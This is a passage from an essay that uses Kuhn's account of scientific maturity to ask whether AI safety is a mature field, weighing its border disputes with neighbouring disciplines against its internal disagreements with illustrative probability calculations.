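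Kuhn's two exceptions cover only part of the field. The exception for fields that serve an outside need may explain quarrels over institutes, conferences and licensing laws, but it doesn't explain why researchers disagree on solutions. Medicine also serves an outside need, yet medical researchers largely agree on how to test a drug.

The exception for fields formed by combining older ones, such as biochemistry, applies to the parts of AI safety that use working methods from computer security and machine learning. It does not extend to judging whether a safeguard will hold in a system that does not yet exist, because none of the parent fields had a method for doing that.

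### Several contested borders at once

A Kuhnian could accept that a single ownership dispute is weak evidence of immaturity, but reply that AI safety has disputes with four neighbouring fields at once, as well as disagreements among its own members, and that weak signs can add up. For example, Fanelli and Glänzel mention a later review that combined Cole's evidence with other results and found a clear ranking of the sciences where Cole had found none.

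The arithmetic supports this reply if the disputes are independent. Suppose again, for illustration, that a dispute on any one border occurs in 80 per cent of immature fields and 60 per cent of mature ones. Four such disputes would give a likelihood ratio of (80/60)⁴, or about 3.2, and would raise the probability of immaturity from 50 to 76 per cent. But if one event, such as a sudden increase in funding, caused all four, they would count as one dispute and the probability would rise only to 57 per cent.

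Several of the disputes over AI safety grew as money and political attention arrived, so they are probably not independent of one another. The case of medicine also suggests that such disputes don't necessarily show that a science is immature, since several outside groups claimed a part in physicians' decisions while medical science was doing very well.

Internal disagreement raises the probability of immaturity much more than a border dispute does. With the illustrative ratio of 8, a deep dispute over standards would alone raise it from 50 to 89 per cent. One border dispute would then bring it to 91 per cent, and four independent ones to 96. The Kuhnian's reply therefore depends mostly on the disagreement over solutions, whether or not there are also border disputes.

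A better version of the reply depends on what the outsiders are claiming. In Kuhn's account, outsiders can hardly follow a mature science, let alone offer to do its central work. No theologian proposed a rival treatment for kidney failure, but safety engineers, security specialists and ethicists do propose their own ways of finding out whether an AI system is safe, which is the central task of AI safety. They may be able to do this because safety researchers have no accepted solution that a newcomer would first have to learn.

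This version is more persuasive, but it can fail, as the case of statistics shows. Statistics already had a paradigm when computer scientists brought their own methods to data analysis, but most statisticians still worked in the same broad way. AI safety researchers face similar competition from outside but have no comparable agreement among themselves.
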